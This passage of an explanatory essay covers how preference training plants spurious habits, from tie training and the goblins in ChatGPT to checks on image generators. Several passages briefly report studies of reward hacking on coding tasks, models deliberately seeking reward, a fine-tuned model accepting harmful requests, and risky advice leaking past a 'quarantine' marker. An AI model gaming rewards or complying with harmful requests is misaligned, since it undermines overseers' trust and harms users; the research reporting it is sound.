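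Planting the correlation makes these experiments less realistic. A planted feature usually tracks quality more closely than a ring on a hand would, and most of these experiments use text, where it is easy to change one detail and leave the rest alone.

### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares three ways of training a language model on such data: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers marked as good or bad. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about a document. The planted correlation had a strength of 10 per cent in some runs and 90 per cent in others.

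The study used two kinds of artefact. With "feature ambiguity", an irrelevant feature accompanies the right answers, so two rules fit the training data. With "distributional narrowness", the training examples cover only a small part of what the model will face.

Accuracy often fell when the planted correlation was stronger, and no method was best in every case. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with a lot of context, such as the document questions. Both settings contained a planted correlation, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the weaker one reduced accuracy.

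DPO learns only from differences within a pair, so it learns almost nothing about rings from a pair in which both hands have one. Supervised fine-tuning has no losing picture to compare with, so it learns the ring along with everything else in the picture. Switching from one method to the other may therefore remove one source of rings and leave another.

### Reward models that ignore the picture

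People can also plant a correlation by accident. The losing answers in POVID, a public preference dataset, are correct answers to questions about pictures with invented details inserted. On this dataset, a reward model can mark down answers that contain irrelevant description instead of checking each answer against the picture, as it is supposed to.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested reward models that score written answers about a picture, rather than generated pictures, on POVID and two similar datasets. On new pairs from the dataset they were trained on, the models chose the right answer 91.4 per cent of the time on average. Models trained and tested without the pictures scored only 1.2 points lower. On the other two datasets, the average for models given the pictures fell to 68.1 per cent. The model trained on POVID scored 100 per cent on its own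 dataset but as low as 47.8 per cent on the others, which is worse than guessing.

Li and colleagues measured the reliance on text by using the text-only model to divide each unfamiliar test set into the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong. The ordinary model, which also received the pictures, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may be hard for any model, so the gap probably overstates the reliance. In a more direct test, they removed the pictures from the ordinary models' input, which lowered their accuracy on familiar data by only 2.8 points.

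The text-only models must have learned patterns in the wording other than length, because they remained highly accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets. Length had been the obvious explanation, since the longer answer won 67.8 per cent of the time in one dataset.

The proposed correction trains a text-only copy alongside the main model and gives each pair the weight

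L_text / (L_full + L_text).

Here L_text is the text-only copy's loss on the pair and L_full is the main model's. Pairs count for less when the text alone predicts them well and for more when they require the picture. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4 to 90.2.

The correction also helped when Li and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. Without selection, the answers scored 43.4 on a general test called MM-Vet. An ordinary reward model trained on one of the datasets, RLHF-V, picked answers that scored 39.9, while the corrected version picked answers that scored 44.5.

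For an image generator, the closest equivalent would be a copy of the reward model that is given the pictures but not the prompt. It would give more weight to votes in which the usual favourite lost because the prompt asked for something else, such as a blurred train. This could help with the biases towards polished pictures and attractive faces, but not with rings, because the ring and the well-formed hand are both in the picture.

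A copy that detected only whether each hand had a ring would help, but nobody would build one without already suspecting that rings were the spurious feature. In the invented example of 200 hands, the weights at the start of training would reduce the ringed hands' share of the wins from 65.6 to about 54 per cent. In a reward model that detects only rings, the best-fitting bonus for a ring would fall from 0.65 to about 0.17.

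### How ties shrink a false preference

Tie training, the remedy that Thornley and colleagues proposed, can work even when developers don't suspect a particular false correlation. Developers collect pairs of items that have equal true value but differ in irrelevant ways, and label one item in each pair the winner at random. They then add these pairs to the ordinary training data, without changing the training formula.

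Suppose a reward model adds a bonus w to the score of any hand with a ring. For two equally good hands, one ringed and one bare, each label is equally likely, so the average loss and its slope are

L(w) = −½ [log σ(w) + log σ(−w)],

dL/dw = ½ [σ(w) − σ(−w)] = ½ tanh(w/2).

The slope has the same sign as w and is zero only when w is zero. Training moves w down the slope, so these pairs always push it towards zero. The labels are balanced, but the one that contradicts the current bonus has more effect. At w = 0.65, a label that favours the bare hand pushes the bonus down with a strength of 0.66, while a label that favours the ring pushes it up with a strength of 0.34.

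Ordinary votes still push the bonus up, so it settles somewhere between zero and its old value. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a limit on what remains. If a is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, then in the simplest case

new weight / old weight ≤ a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·t),

where s is the average squared difference in the irrelevant feature between the two items of an ordinary pair, and t is the same average for the ties. More ties reduce the weight further, and so do ties with a stronger contrast.

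Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- Some features determine true value and the rest are irrelevant. Changing an irrelevant feature does not change which item people prefer.
- Score differences stay small enough to treat the logistic curve as a straight line.
- The two items in a tie match on every feature that matters, and the labels are random.
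- Adding ties does not strengthen the remaining pull towards the irrelevant features through their correlations with features that matter. With only one irrelevant feature, the weight shrinks without this condition.

A real reward model breaks the first assumption, and often the third, since score differences of one or two points are common. When score differences were large in the linear experiments, the simple formula underestimated the weight on irrelevant features. The slope calculation above holds for a bonus of any size, so the push towards zero does not depend on small differences. In further experiments, near-ties also worked as long as the items differed much more in irrelevant features than in relevant ones.

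### Planted hotels and emojis

Moya and colleagues also tested ties where the assumptions fail. The small neural network's accuracy had stayed at about 25 per cent no matter how many ordinary pairs it was given. Replacing a quarter of the data with ties raised its accuracy to about 70 per cent.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. Seven other details, including lobby size and the age of the building, were irrelevant but correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. In the runs that used ties, ties made up 30 per cent of the data. In a high-contrast tie, one hotel had the most impressive irrelevant details and the other the least impressive. The table shows accuracy with the correlation intact, removed and reversed.

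| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Without ties, the model still beat chance when the correlation was reversed, so it had learned something about real quality as well as the irrelevant details. The low-contrast ties are a useful control because they add the same amount of data, so the further gain from 76.9 to 86.7 per cent must come from the contrast. In a separate series of runs, the model gained 11.4 points on the reversed test when ties made up a tenth of the data, about half of what it gained when they made up half.

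Training on a tie does not change the model if it already gives both items the same score, because the slope is then zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests scoring a pool of ties with a model trained on ordinary pairs and keeping those with the largest score gaps. In the paper's version of the hotel test, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 per cent accuracy with the correlation reversed, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 random ties.

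Their second task resembles the ring case more closely. They inserted emojis into pairs of safe and unsafe answers so that the safe answer, which always won, usually had more of them. To make a tie, they paired a safe answer with a copy of itself that had no emojis. When they reversed the correlation, accuracy was 68.4 per cent with 500 selected ties and 59.3 per cent with 500 random ones. Selecting the ties improved accuracy but left many errors, even though the experimenters knew exactly which feature to remove.

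### Ringed and bare hands of equal quality

A developer could make the same kind of tie by editing the ring out of a picture of a hand. The developer should also edit rings into pictures of bare hands, so that traces of editing don't become a new clue.

Before labelling such pairs evenly, the developer should show them to raters. The pairs are ties if raters choose the ringed hand about half the time. If they choose it clearly more often, they like rings, and splitting the labels evenly would override that preference.

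Suppose 300 of these pairs, all ties, are added to 700 random pairs from the invented example. With a base rate of 20 per cent, 224 of the random pairs contain one ringed hand and one bare one, and the ringed hand wins 147 of these. The ties add 150 wins for each side. Ringed hands now win 297 of 524 comparisons, or 57 per cent, and the crude reward model's bonus for rings falls from 0.65 to 0.27. If training then reaches the ideal solution at β = 0.1, the generator puts a ring on 79 per cent of hands, instead of the 99 per cent it would reach without the ties. Removing more than half of the bonus can therefore leave most of the rings. A reward model that can also judge form would do better, because it starts with a smaller bonus.

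*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a more aggressive option, which is to label every tie against the bias. In this example, adding 70 ties that are all labeled in favor of the bare hand would bring the totals to 147 each and cancel the bonus. But the right number of ties depends on what else the reward model can detect. A model that scored form perfectly would have had no ring bonus, and the same 70 ties would train it to subtract about 0.85 from any hand with a ring. Labels split evenly between the two hands can't overshoot like this, because their effect stops once the bonus reaches zero.

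Someone has to notice the rings before they can edit them in and out. The alternative is to collect varied ties, for example by letting raters mark two pictures as equally good and keeping those pairs for training. In the invented example, about 30 per cent of random pairs of equally well-formed hands differ in whether they have a ring, so training on these ties would weaken the ring bonus even if nobody had thought of rings. The pictures would have to come from an early checkpoint, though, because once 99 per cent of hands have a ring, only about 2 per cent of random pairs include a hand without one.

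The remedy also depends on the judgement of whoever decides that two pictures are equally good. In a discussion of their proposal, Thornley and colleagues accept that ties can't make a model's judgement better than the judgement used to select them. Careful raters can correct a bias caused by hasty votes, but not one they share.

### From text to pictures

The theory carries over most easily because it concerns features and votes, not words. Reward models for text and images use the same training loss, and many image generators use the same training methods as language models. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 text-to-image models in *The Alignment Illusion* and found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 used reinforcement learning from human feedback, mostly through DPO or related methods. They could not determine whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image did.

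Duan and colleagues showed directly that corrupted preference data can plant chosen visual associations in image reward models too. Because they manipulated the data deliberately, their experiments provide little evidence of how often ordinary votes have the same effect by chance.

The effect sizes in the text experiments are a poor guide to image generators. The irrelevant hotel details correlated almost perfectly with quality, whereas a ring would predict a well-formed hand much less reliably. The hotel test also measured how often a model chose correctly between two options, which is what a reward model does. A generator has to produce the picture, and if the KL penalty is weak, a small error in the reward can cause a large change in its output.

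An image version of the emoji test would fill much of this gap. Researchers could take a set of hand pictures that people have voted on, edit rings into most of the winners, train a reward model and a generator on the votes, and count the rings in the generated pictures at several values of β. Repeating the training with ties would show how much reducing the reward model's bonus for rings also reduces the number of rings in the generated pictures.

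## The goblins in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI had to track down a false clue that, unlike the ones in those experiments, nobody had planted. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers that had nothing to do with them. In April 2026 the company published an account of its investigation and named the reward it held responsible, which nobody has done for the wedding rings.

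### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

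Nobody found this especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gives only the relative increase of 175 per cent, which could mean a rise from 4 to 11 appearances in a million answers. The company also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported complaints that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". In a second internal analysis, OpenAI connected the creatures with Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. It retired Nerdy in mid-March.

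By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried it in Codex, the company's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the new model still used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had.

### Nerdy's share of the mentions

Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses shows how concentrated the habit was:

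- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the overall average
- Everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the overall average

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response (26.7 / 0.34).

OpenAI argues that an internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. That is a fair argument against a fashion, but a reward is not the only other possible explanation for the concentration. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. Nerdy also had its own system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), which included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". A model might respond to that with goblins even if no reward favoured them. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the quirkiness.

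Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after the company retired Nerdy. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else, the overall rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. The drop confirms that the Nerdy setting mattered. But withdrawing a system prompt doesn't undo what a model has learned, so this doesn't show how much of the effect came from the prompt and how much from the reward.

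### The reward for a nerdy style

OpenAI used Codex to help compare answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

A neutral reward would score the creature answers higher in about half of the datasets. How surprising 76.2 per cent is depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. The smallest number that fits is 21, with the creature answers ahead in 16. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, the creature answers would come out ahead in 16 or more about 1.3 per cent of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be rarer still. The company had apparently compared several rewards,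 which makes one striking result by chance more likely, but it suspected the personality training before it looked. The result is therefore good evidence that creature answers scored higher under this reward, though OpenAI does not say by how much.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks simply involve more goblins and also get higher scores, but the answers may still differ in other ways. An answer with a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and this reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The goblin itself may not have raised the score, just as a ring wouldn't raise the score of a hand if raters looked only at the hand's form. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would show whether it did, but OpenAI reports no such test. OpenAI's summary is that it "unknowingly" gave particularly high rewards for metaphors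 with creatures.

The distinction hardly affects how the habit grows, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, along with whatever words they contain. It would matter to someone who wanted to keep the playful style without the goblins, because a reward for playfulness could favour some other whimsical word next.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward could not directly explain goblins in conversations without it. The investigators therefore tracked the mention rates during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

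This is compatible with the 78-fold gap. Suppose training adds 1.4 to the log odds of a goblin in every kind of answer, which multiplies the odds by about four. A rate of 1 per cent under the Nerdy prompt becomes 3.9 per cent, and a rate of 0.0125 per cent elsewhere becomes 0.051 per cent. Nerdy answers are still nearly 80 times as likely to contain a goblin. One would expect this equal relative growth if training had made the word more likely in general, without changing how much more likely the Nerdy prompt already made it.

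A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that produces more goblins in one context can produce more in others. The formula for the ideal solution does not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately and leaves the probabilities unchanged where no reward applies.

A short calculation shows why ordinary training might not remove them again. Let p be the chance of a goblin in some context and θ the logarithm of its odds. If answers with a goblin earn R₁ on average and answers without one earn R₀, the average reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, and its slope is

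d(average reward)/dθ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

Training that follows this slope increases θ where goblins raise the reward and decreases it where they lower the reward, but the change is tiny when goblins are rare because it is proportional to p(1 − p). At goblin rates of 3.9 per cent under the Nerdy prompt and 0.051 per cent in ordinary answers, a penalty on goblins in ordinary answers would have about 75 times less effect on θ than an equally large bonus under the Nerdy prompt, given the same number of training prompts of each kind. The model seldom produces a goblin in an ordinary answer, so training has few examples to penalize.

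Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that training on more varied tasks with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across many of them. It is mainly concerned with traits such as deliberately seeking reward, but a goblin metaphor can also be used across many tasks, including answers about tax, chemistry or software, so Nerdy tasks on quite different subjects could all have strengthened the same habit. This would explain why the habit was not tied to a subject, but not why it appeared without the Nerdy prompt, where goblins received no Nerdy reward.

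### How far a trained habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the goblin case to test this kind of spread directly. They had a language model write answers containing the word "goblin" to a wide range of questions, then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on those answers. They trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts and tested every copy under the other prompts too. To measure how narrow the habit was, they took the goblin rate under the training prompt and subtracted the average rate under prompts that did not ask for goblins.

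A copy trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under most other prompts, while some copies trained under more unusual prompts did so mostly under the prompt they were trained with. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, and that training changes this persona when the training prompt resembles it.

To test this, they measured each prompt's distance from the default before fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model, averaged its internal activity at the last word of the input, and compared the averages for different prompts. Across goblins and three other habits, prompts further from the default produced narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

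They also changed the distance deliberately. In one test, they first used web text unrelated to goblins to train a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would with no system prompt. After they taught it the goblin habit, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 51.3 percentage points, compared with 61.9 without the first step. The same step reduced the gap for reward hacking on coding tasks from 18.5 points to almost zero. These results support their explanation, although the effect for goblins was modest.

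When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then taught it the same habit under a persona, the gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. But the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins by default, so it is unsurprising that they appeared everywhere afterwards. The order of training may still be relevant to ChatGPT. If a new model learns to mention goblins sometimes from its general fine-tuning data, the habit already exists outside the Nerdy setting, and a later reward for a nerdy style doesn't have to spread it there.

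These goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning on answers that all contained the word, whereas the Nerdy reward acted on a model that used it only occasionally. The experiments show that a habit learned under one prompt can spread, and they suggest what affects how far it spreads, but we can't infer from them how much of ChatGPT's habit spread this way.

Researchers have also seen behaviour leak from conditions designed to contain it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models an invented "quarantine" marker, meant to confine bad behaviour to prompts that included it. After the models had learned to give risky advice, prompts resembling the training prompt could bring the behaviour back. Replacing the marker with English synonyms or negating the instruction often had the same effect, though the strength varied a great deal between training runs. Something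 similar might explain why employees noticed the goblins so quickly in Codex. Codex had no Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI jokes that it is "quite nerdy", and a coding assistant's context may share some of the features that the model had learned to associate with goblins.

### From answers to training data

The goblins could also spread from one model to the next through training data. Developers often use a model's answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made a word more common in those answers, a model trained on them learns the word by imitation, even where the reward does not apply. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, the model mentions goblins more often, and its answers become training data that make it more likely to use the word.

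Such a loop grows faster when more of the training data comes from the previous model. In an invented example, human-written answers mention goblins 0.1 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning triples whatever rate a model starts with. The first model ends at 0.3 per cent. If half of the next model's fine-tuning examples come from the first, it starts at 0.2 per cent and ends at 0.6. With the same mix, the third ends at 1.05 per cent and the fourth at about 1.7. If only a quarter of the examples came from the previous model, the rate would level off at 0.9 per cent. In general, while the word is rare, growth continues if the multiplier times the share of reused answers is greater than one.

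Without the reward, the habit would become less common with each round of reuse. If the rate started at 0.3 per cent and half the examples were reused, it would fall to 0.2, then 0.15, and gradually return to 0.1. This assumes developers pick the examples without regard to their scores. If they keep only the answers rated highly by a reward that favours goblins, the selection itself helps amplify the habit.

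A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", so the model could have picked up the habit this way. OpenAI does not report how many examples there were, how many of them an earlier model had written, or whether they were more common than in the data for GPT-5.4. It also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was active when GPT-5.5 was trained. The goblins could therefore have returned because of the old examples, the reward or both. The loop is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it than for the finding that the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

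Image generators could develop the same kind of loop. Krea's engineers kept AI-generated pictures out of pretraining, but a team that fine-tunes a generator on the best pictures from its predecessor could teach it to reproduce an irrelevant detail, such as a ring, along with the good lighting.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI removed the training reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. The search had by then found several of these words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, so deleting every example that mentions an animal would also delete sensible answers about animals.

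These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduced the wording. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was visible in a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Public amusement at the rule seems to have prompted the company to publish its explanation.

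An instruction changes what the model writes without changing what it has learned, so some of the learned behaviour can remain. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and with no system prompt it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26.2 per cent, whereas the original model accepted none. Goblins may be easier to suppress, because banning a list of words is more precise than asking a model to recognise harm. OpenAI published a command that removes the ban from Codex, so users could compare its answers with and without the ban, but the company reported no counts of its own.

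A different remedy would limit the spread during training. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty for changes to a reference persona. In reinforcement learning on coding problems, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 42 to 55 per cent of cases. With the penalty, the figure was at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. A similar penalty could in principle have penalized ChatGPT for mentioning goblins without the Nerdy prompt, but nobody has published a test of it on a stylistic habit learned from a reward.

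### The missing retraining run

OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear how many of the goblins the reward caused. The parallel rise with and without the prompt is consistent with a habit that spread from Nerdy training, but another reward or a batch of fine-tuning data could have raised both rates. OpenAI itself says only that the evidence suggests transfer.

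A direct test would train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count the goblins in each copy's ordinary answers. Training a second pair on filtered data would show how much the old examples contributed. If goblins disappear from later models, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together.

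This may not matter much to the company, since both changes were sensible and retraining a large model is expensive. The case that the reward was a major cause is also considerably stronger than the case for any explanation of the rings. It rests on a difference in the reward's scores within the same tasks, and the company had deliberately tied that reward to the setting where the goblins were concentrated.

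### Counting words and counting rings

The investigation relied throughout on words being easy to count. A text search can find "goblin" in millions of answers with almost no errors, though someone still has to decide where the word is appropriate. Counting rings in pictures is harder because a detector first has to find the hands in each picture and determine whether a few bright pixels on a finger are a ring.

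Small errors in that decision can hide the early growth of a habit. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of rings and wrongly reports one on 2 per cent of bare hands. If the share of hands with rings rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the share the detector reports rises from about 2.5 to 3.9 per cent. The true rate quadruples, but the measured rate rises by little more than half, because most of the reported rings are mistakes. These errors hardly matter once most hands have rings.

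Text is also already divided into words that can be counted. A developer who had never heard of the goblins could rank every word by how much its use had grown between two models, and would probably find "goblin" near the top. Pictures have no fixed vocabulary, so a developer has to choose which objects, colours and poses to look for.

Filtering the training data is harder for the same reason. A developer could search the captions for "ring", but the search would miss pictures of rings whose captions don't mention them, and those are the most likely to teach a generator to draw rings unasked.

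## Why developers miss a recurring detail

A developer who suspects that a generator draws too many rings can count them, even with an imperfect detector. Most routine checks are unlikely to prompt that suspicion, because they score one picture at a time or compare two, then average the results. The DeepMind panellist noticed the rings only after a colleague posted several generated hands.

### One hand and many hands

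A ring looks normal on any one hand. The fault is how often rings appear, which developers can't judge from a single picture. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in BigGAN, an older image generator. Each electric guitar it draws looks fine by itself, but BigGAN consistently draws guitars and certain other objects at an angle of about 45 degrees, while real photographs show them in more varied poses.

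Looking at a few pictures in a row is a weak way to spot a recurring detail, because any small set of pictures will share some details by chance. If a picture of a hand can contain any of 1,000 independent details, each with a 20 per cent chance, three pictures will have about eight details in common (1,000 × 0.2³). Six pictures will rarely share any. Rings on six hands in a row would therefore be a clear sign that the generator adds rings too often, but only to someone keeping track of all 1,000 details, and a developer checking hands is more likely to be counting fingers.

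Even people who know which detail to look for can have trouble noticing a change in how often it appears. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, asked 40 people whether two sets of portraits differed in how many faces were smiling. Half the faces in one set smiled, while the share in the other ranged from none to all. The answers changed only gradually as that share rose from 30 to 80 per cent, and much faster outside that range.

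Averaging a large number of single-picture scores does not solve the problem. If pictures with a ring score r₁ on average, pictures without one score r₀, and a share q of the pictures have a ring, then

average score = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀.

This is a straight line in q, so it is highest at 0 or 100 per cent, or flat if rings make no difference. Users might be happiest with rings on a quarter of hands, but no score for single pictures, however accurate, can have its highest average there. The same is true of a model's win rate against a fixed opponent, which is also an average over single pictures.

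### Votes and rising scores

Developers also learn little from pairwise votes between pictures from the same model when a detail appears in almost every picture. If a share p of hands have rings, the chance that exactly one hand in a random pair has one is 2p(1 − p), and raters can only vote for or against rings in those pairs. This chance is 32 per cent when either a fifth or four-fifths of hands have rings, but only about 2 per cent when 99 per cent do, so by then even raters who dislike rings rarely get a chance to vote against them.

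Comparing the new model's images with an older model's can reveal a recurring detail. If 99 per cent of the new model's hands have rings and 20 per cent of the old model's do, only one of the two hands will have a ring in 79 per cent of pairs. But raters who don't mind a single ring will choose for other reasons, even if they would be annoyed after seeing a hundred.

The scores that developers watch may improve even when a model has a bad habit, as FLUX.2-dev's leaderboard score did despite its two. Developers tend to look for a fault when a score drops or somebody complains. Complaints about ChatGPT's manner, for example, prompted OpenAI's first count of goblins. At Krea, Lee and colleagues collected difficult prompts for training their prompt expander partly from staff downvotes and bug reports, which they sorted by type of failure. This works for finding pictures that someone dislikes,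 but a good picture of a hand with a ring on it would probably get no downvote, and a new habit has no category until somebody reports it.

An automatic judge can make the problem worse if it shares the reward model's bias. For example, a judge might add 0.3 to the score of any hand with a ring, as the reward model does in the invented example. Suppose it compares an old model that puts rings on 20 per cent of hands with a new one that puts them on 80 per cent and is otherwise identical. The new model has the only ring in 64 per cent of pairs and wins 57.4 per cent of those. The old model has the only ring in 4 per cent of pairs, and the new model wins 42.6 per cent of those. Each model wins half of the remaining pairs. The new model's overall win rate is therefore 54.5 per cent, which a developer would read as a modest improvement although only the number of rings changed.

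A judge with different tastes would be a better check, but it could agree with people's overall ratings and still miss a particular fault.

### What automatic judges miss in a single picture

VLM judges can inspect far more pictures than people can, but they are unreliable even at spotting faults visible in a single picture. Lee and colleagues report, without giving error rates, that general-purpose VLM judges often missed extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text, which are obvious to people. Krea needed its separate artefact reward because of these misses.

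In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of pictures from 14 open generators. They rated each pair on anatomy, artefacts, style, composition, aesthetics and the presence of the requested objects, as well as overall. Several multimodal language models rated the same pairs. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.46, close to the 0.50 of the reward model PickScore.

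People's overall ratings were strongly correlated with their ratings for every quality except the presence of the requested objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings, however, were highly correlated with the presence of those objects, and GPT-4o's ratings for different qualities had almost no correlation with each other. A judge like Claude 3.5 Sonnet could give a picture credit for containing everything the user asked for when people would care more about its style or artefacts.

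Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested anatomy separately, using 50,000 rendered pictures of a three-dimensional body model, half with normal joint positions and half with impossible ones. A human evaluator classified 78.2 per cent of a sample correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.0 per cent and GPT-4o 51.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A smaller model trained for the task reached only 57.6 per cent. The models often classified normal but energetic poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles but classified the poses no more accurately.

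These models date from 2024. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found nearly the opposite problem. In the study, 112 annotators drew a box around every fault they found in 30,096 generated pictures. On test pictures in which the annotators had found no faults, GPT-5.4 correctly reported none only 11.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 7.6 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for a separate group of people.

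GPT-5.4 scored 0.736 at detecting whether a picture had any artefact, compared with 0.792 for humans, on a measure called F1 that combines missed faults with false alarms. About 59 per cent of the pictures in the whole collection contain an artefact, so a program that flagged every picture would score about 0.74 if the test pictures have the same mix. The instructions asked for a list of faults, which may have encouraged the models to find some. A small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on their annotations did much better, correctly identifying up to 69.7 per cent of the artefact-free pictures.

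Other automatic measures of anatomy have similar limits. For *We Still See Broken Limbs*, Käs, Schönherr and Leibe (2026) collected 10,002 comparisons from ten annotators, who chose which of two pictures made from the same prompt had the more correct anatomy. The annotators marked no preference in 33 per cent of cases. One automatic substitute for these judgements is the confidence score of software that locates a person's joints, which should be lower when a limb is malformed. But Käs and colleagues found that this score correlated only weakly with the annotators' choices. They also warn that ChatGPT may overlook severe distortions.

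Scoring models trained on the annotators' choices predicted those choices more reliably. Käs and colleagues reduced severe anatomical errors to 4.1 per cent by combining preference training with a procedure that generates several pictures and keeps the best. Better scoring models of this kind would still not flag rings, because the annotators were told to consider only anatomy.

### Checking the picture against the prompt

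A prompt-matching check could catch a ring that the user didn't ask for, but most such checks only test whether the image shows what the prompt describes. For "a hand holding a cup", Krea's checklist might cover whether there is a hand, whether there is a cup and whether the hand is holding it, and a ring wouldn't change any of those results.

It is harder to ask what the picture contains beyond the prompt, because a short prompt leaves out almost every detail. The cup has a colour, the arm may have a sleeve, and there is probably a table. A rule against all unrequested details would leave the picture empty, as Ban and colleagues found when one of their backgrounds turned flat white.

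Zhang and colleagues' annotation rules list "extra objects" as a type of fault, but a worked example in their study suggests that unrequested jewellery may not count as one in practice. The caption describes a rock musician sticking out their tongue and holding a sign. It doesn't mention rings, but the musician in the image wears several. The example lists faults where the metal blends into the skin, but it does not count the rings themselves as extra objects.

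### Fréchet Inception Distance

Comparing whole sets of pictures is a more promising approach, since a set does contain information about how common something is. The most widely used measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. As *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) explains, software passes real and generated pictures through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 numbers, called features, for each picture. It summarises each set by the average of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how they vary together. The distance between the real set (r) and the generated set (g) is

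FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower value means that the sets are more alike.

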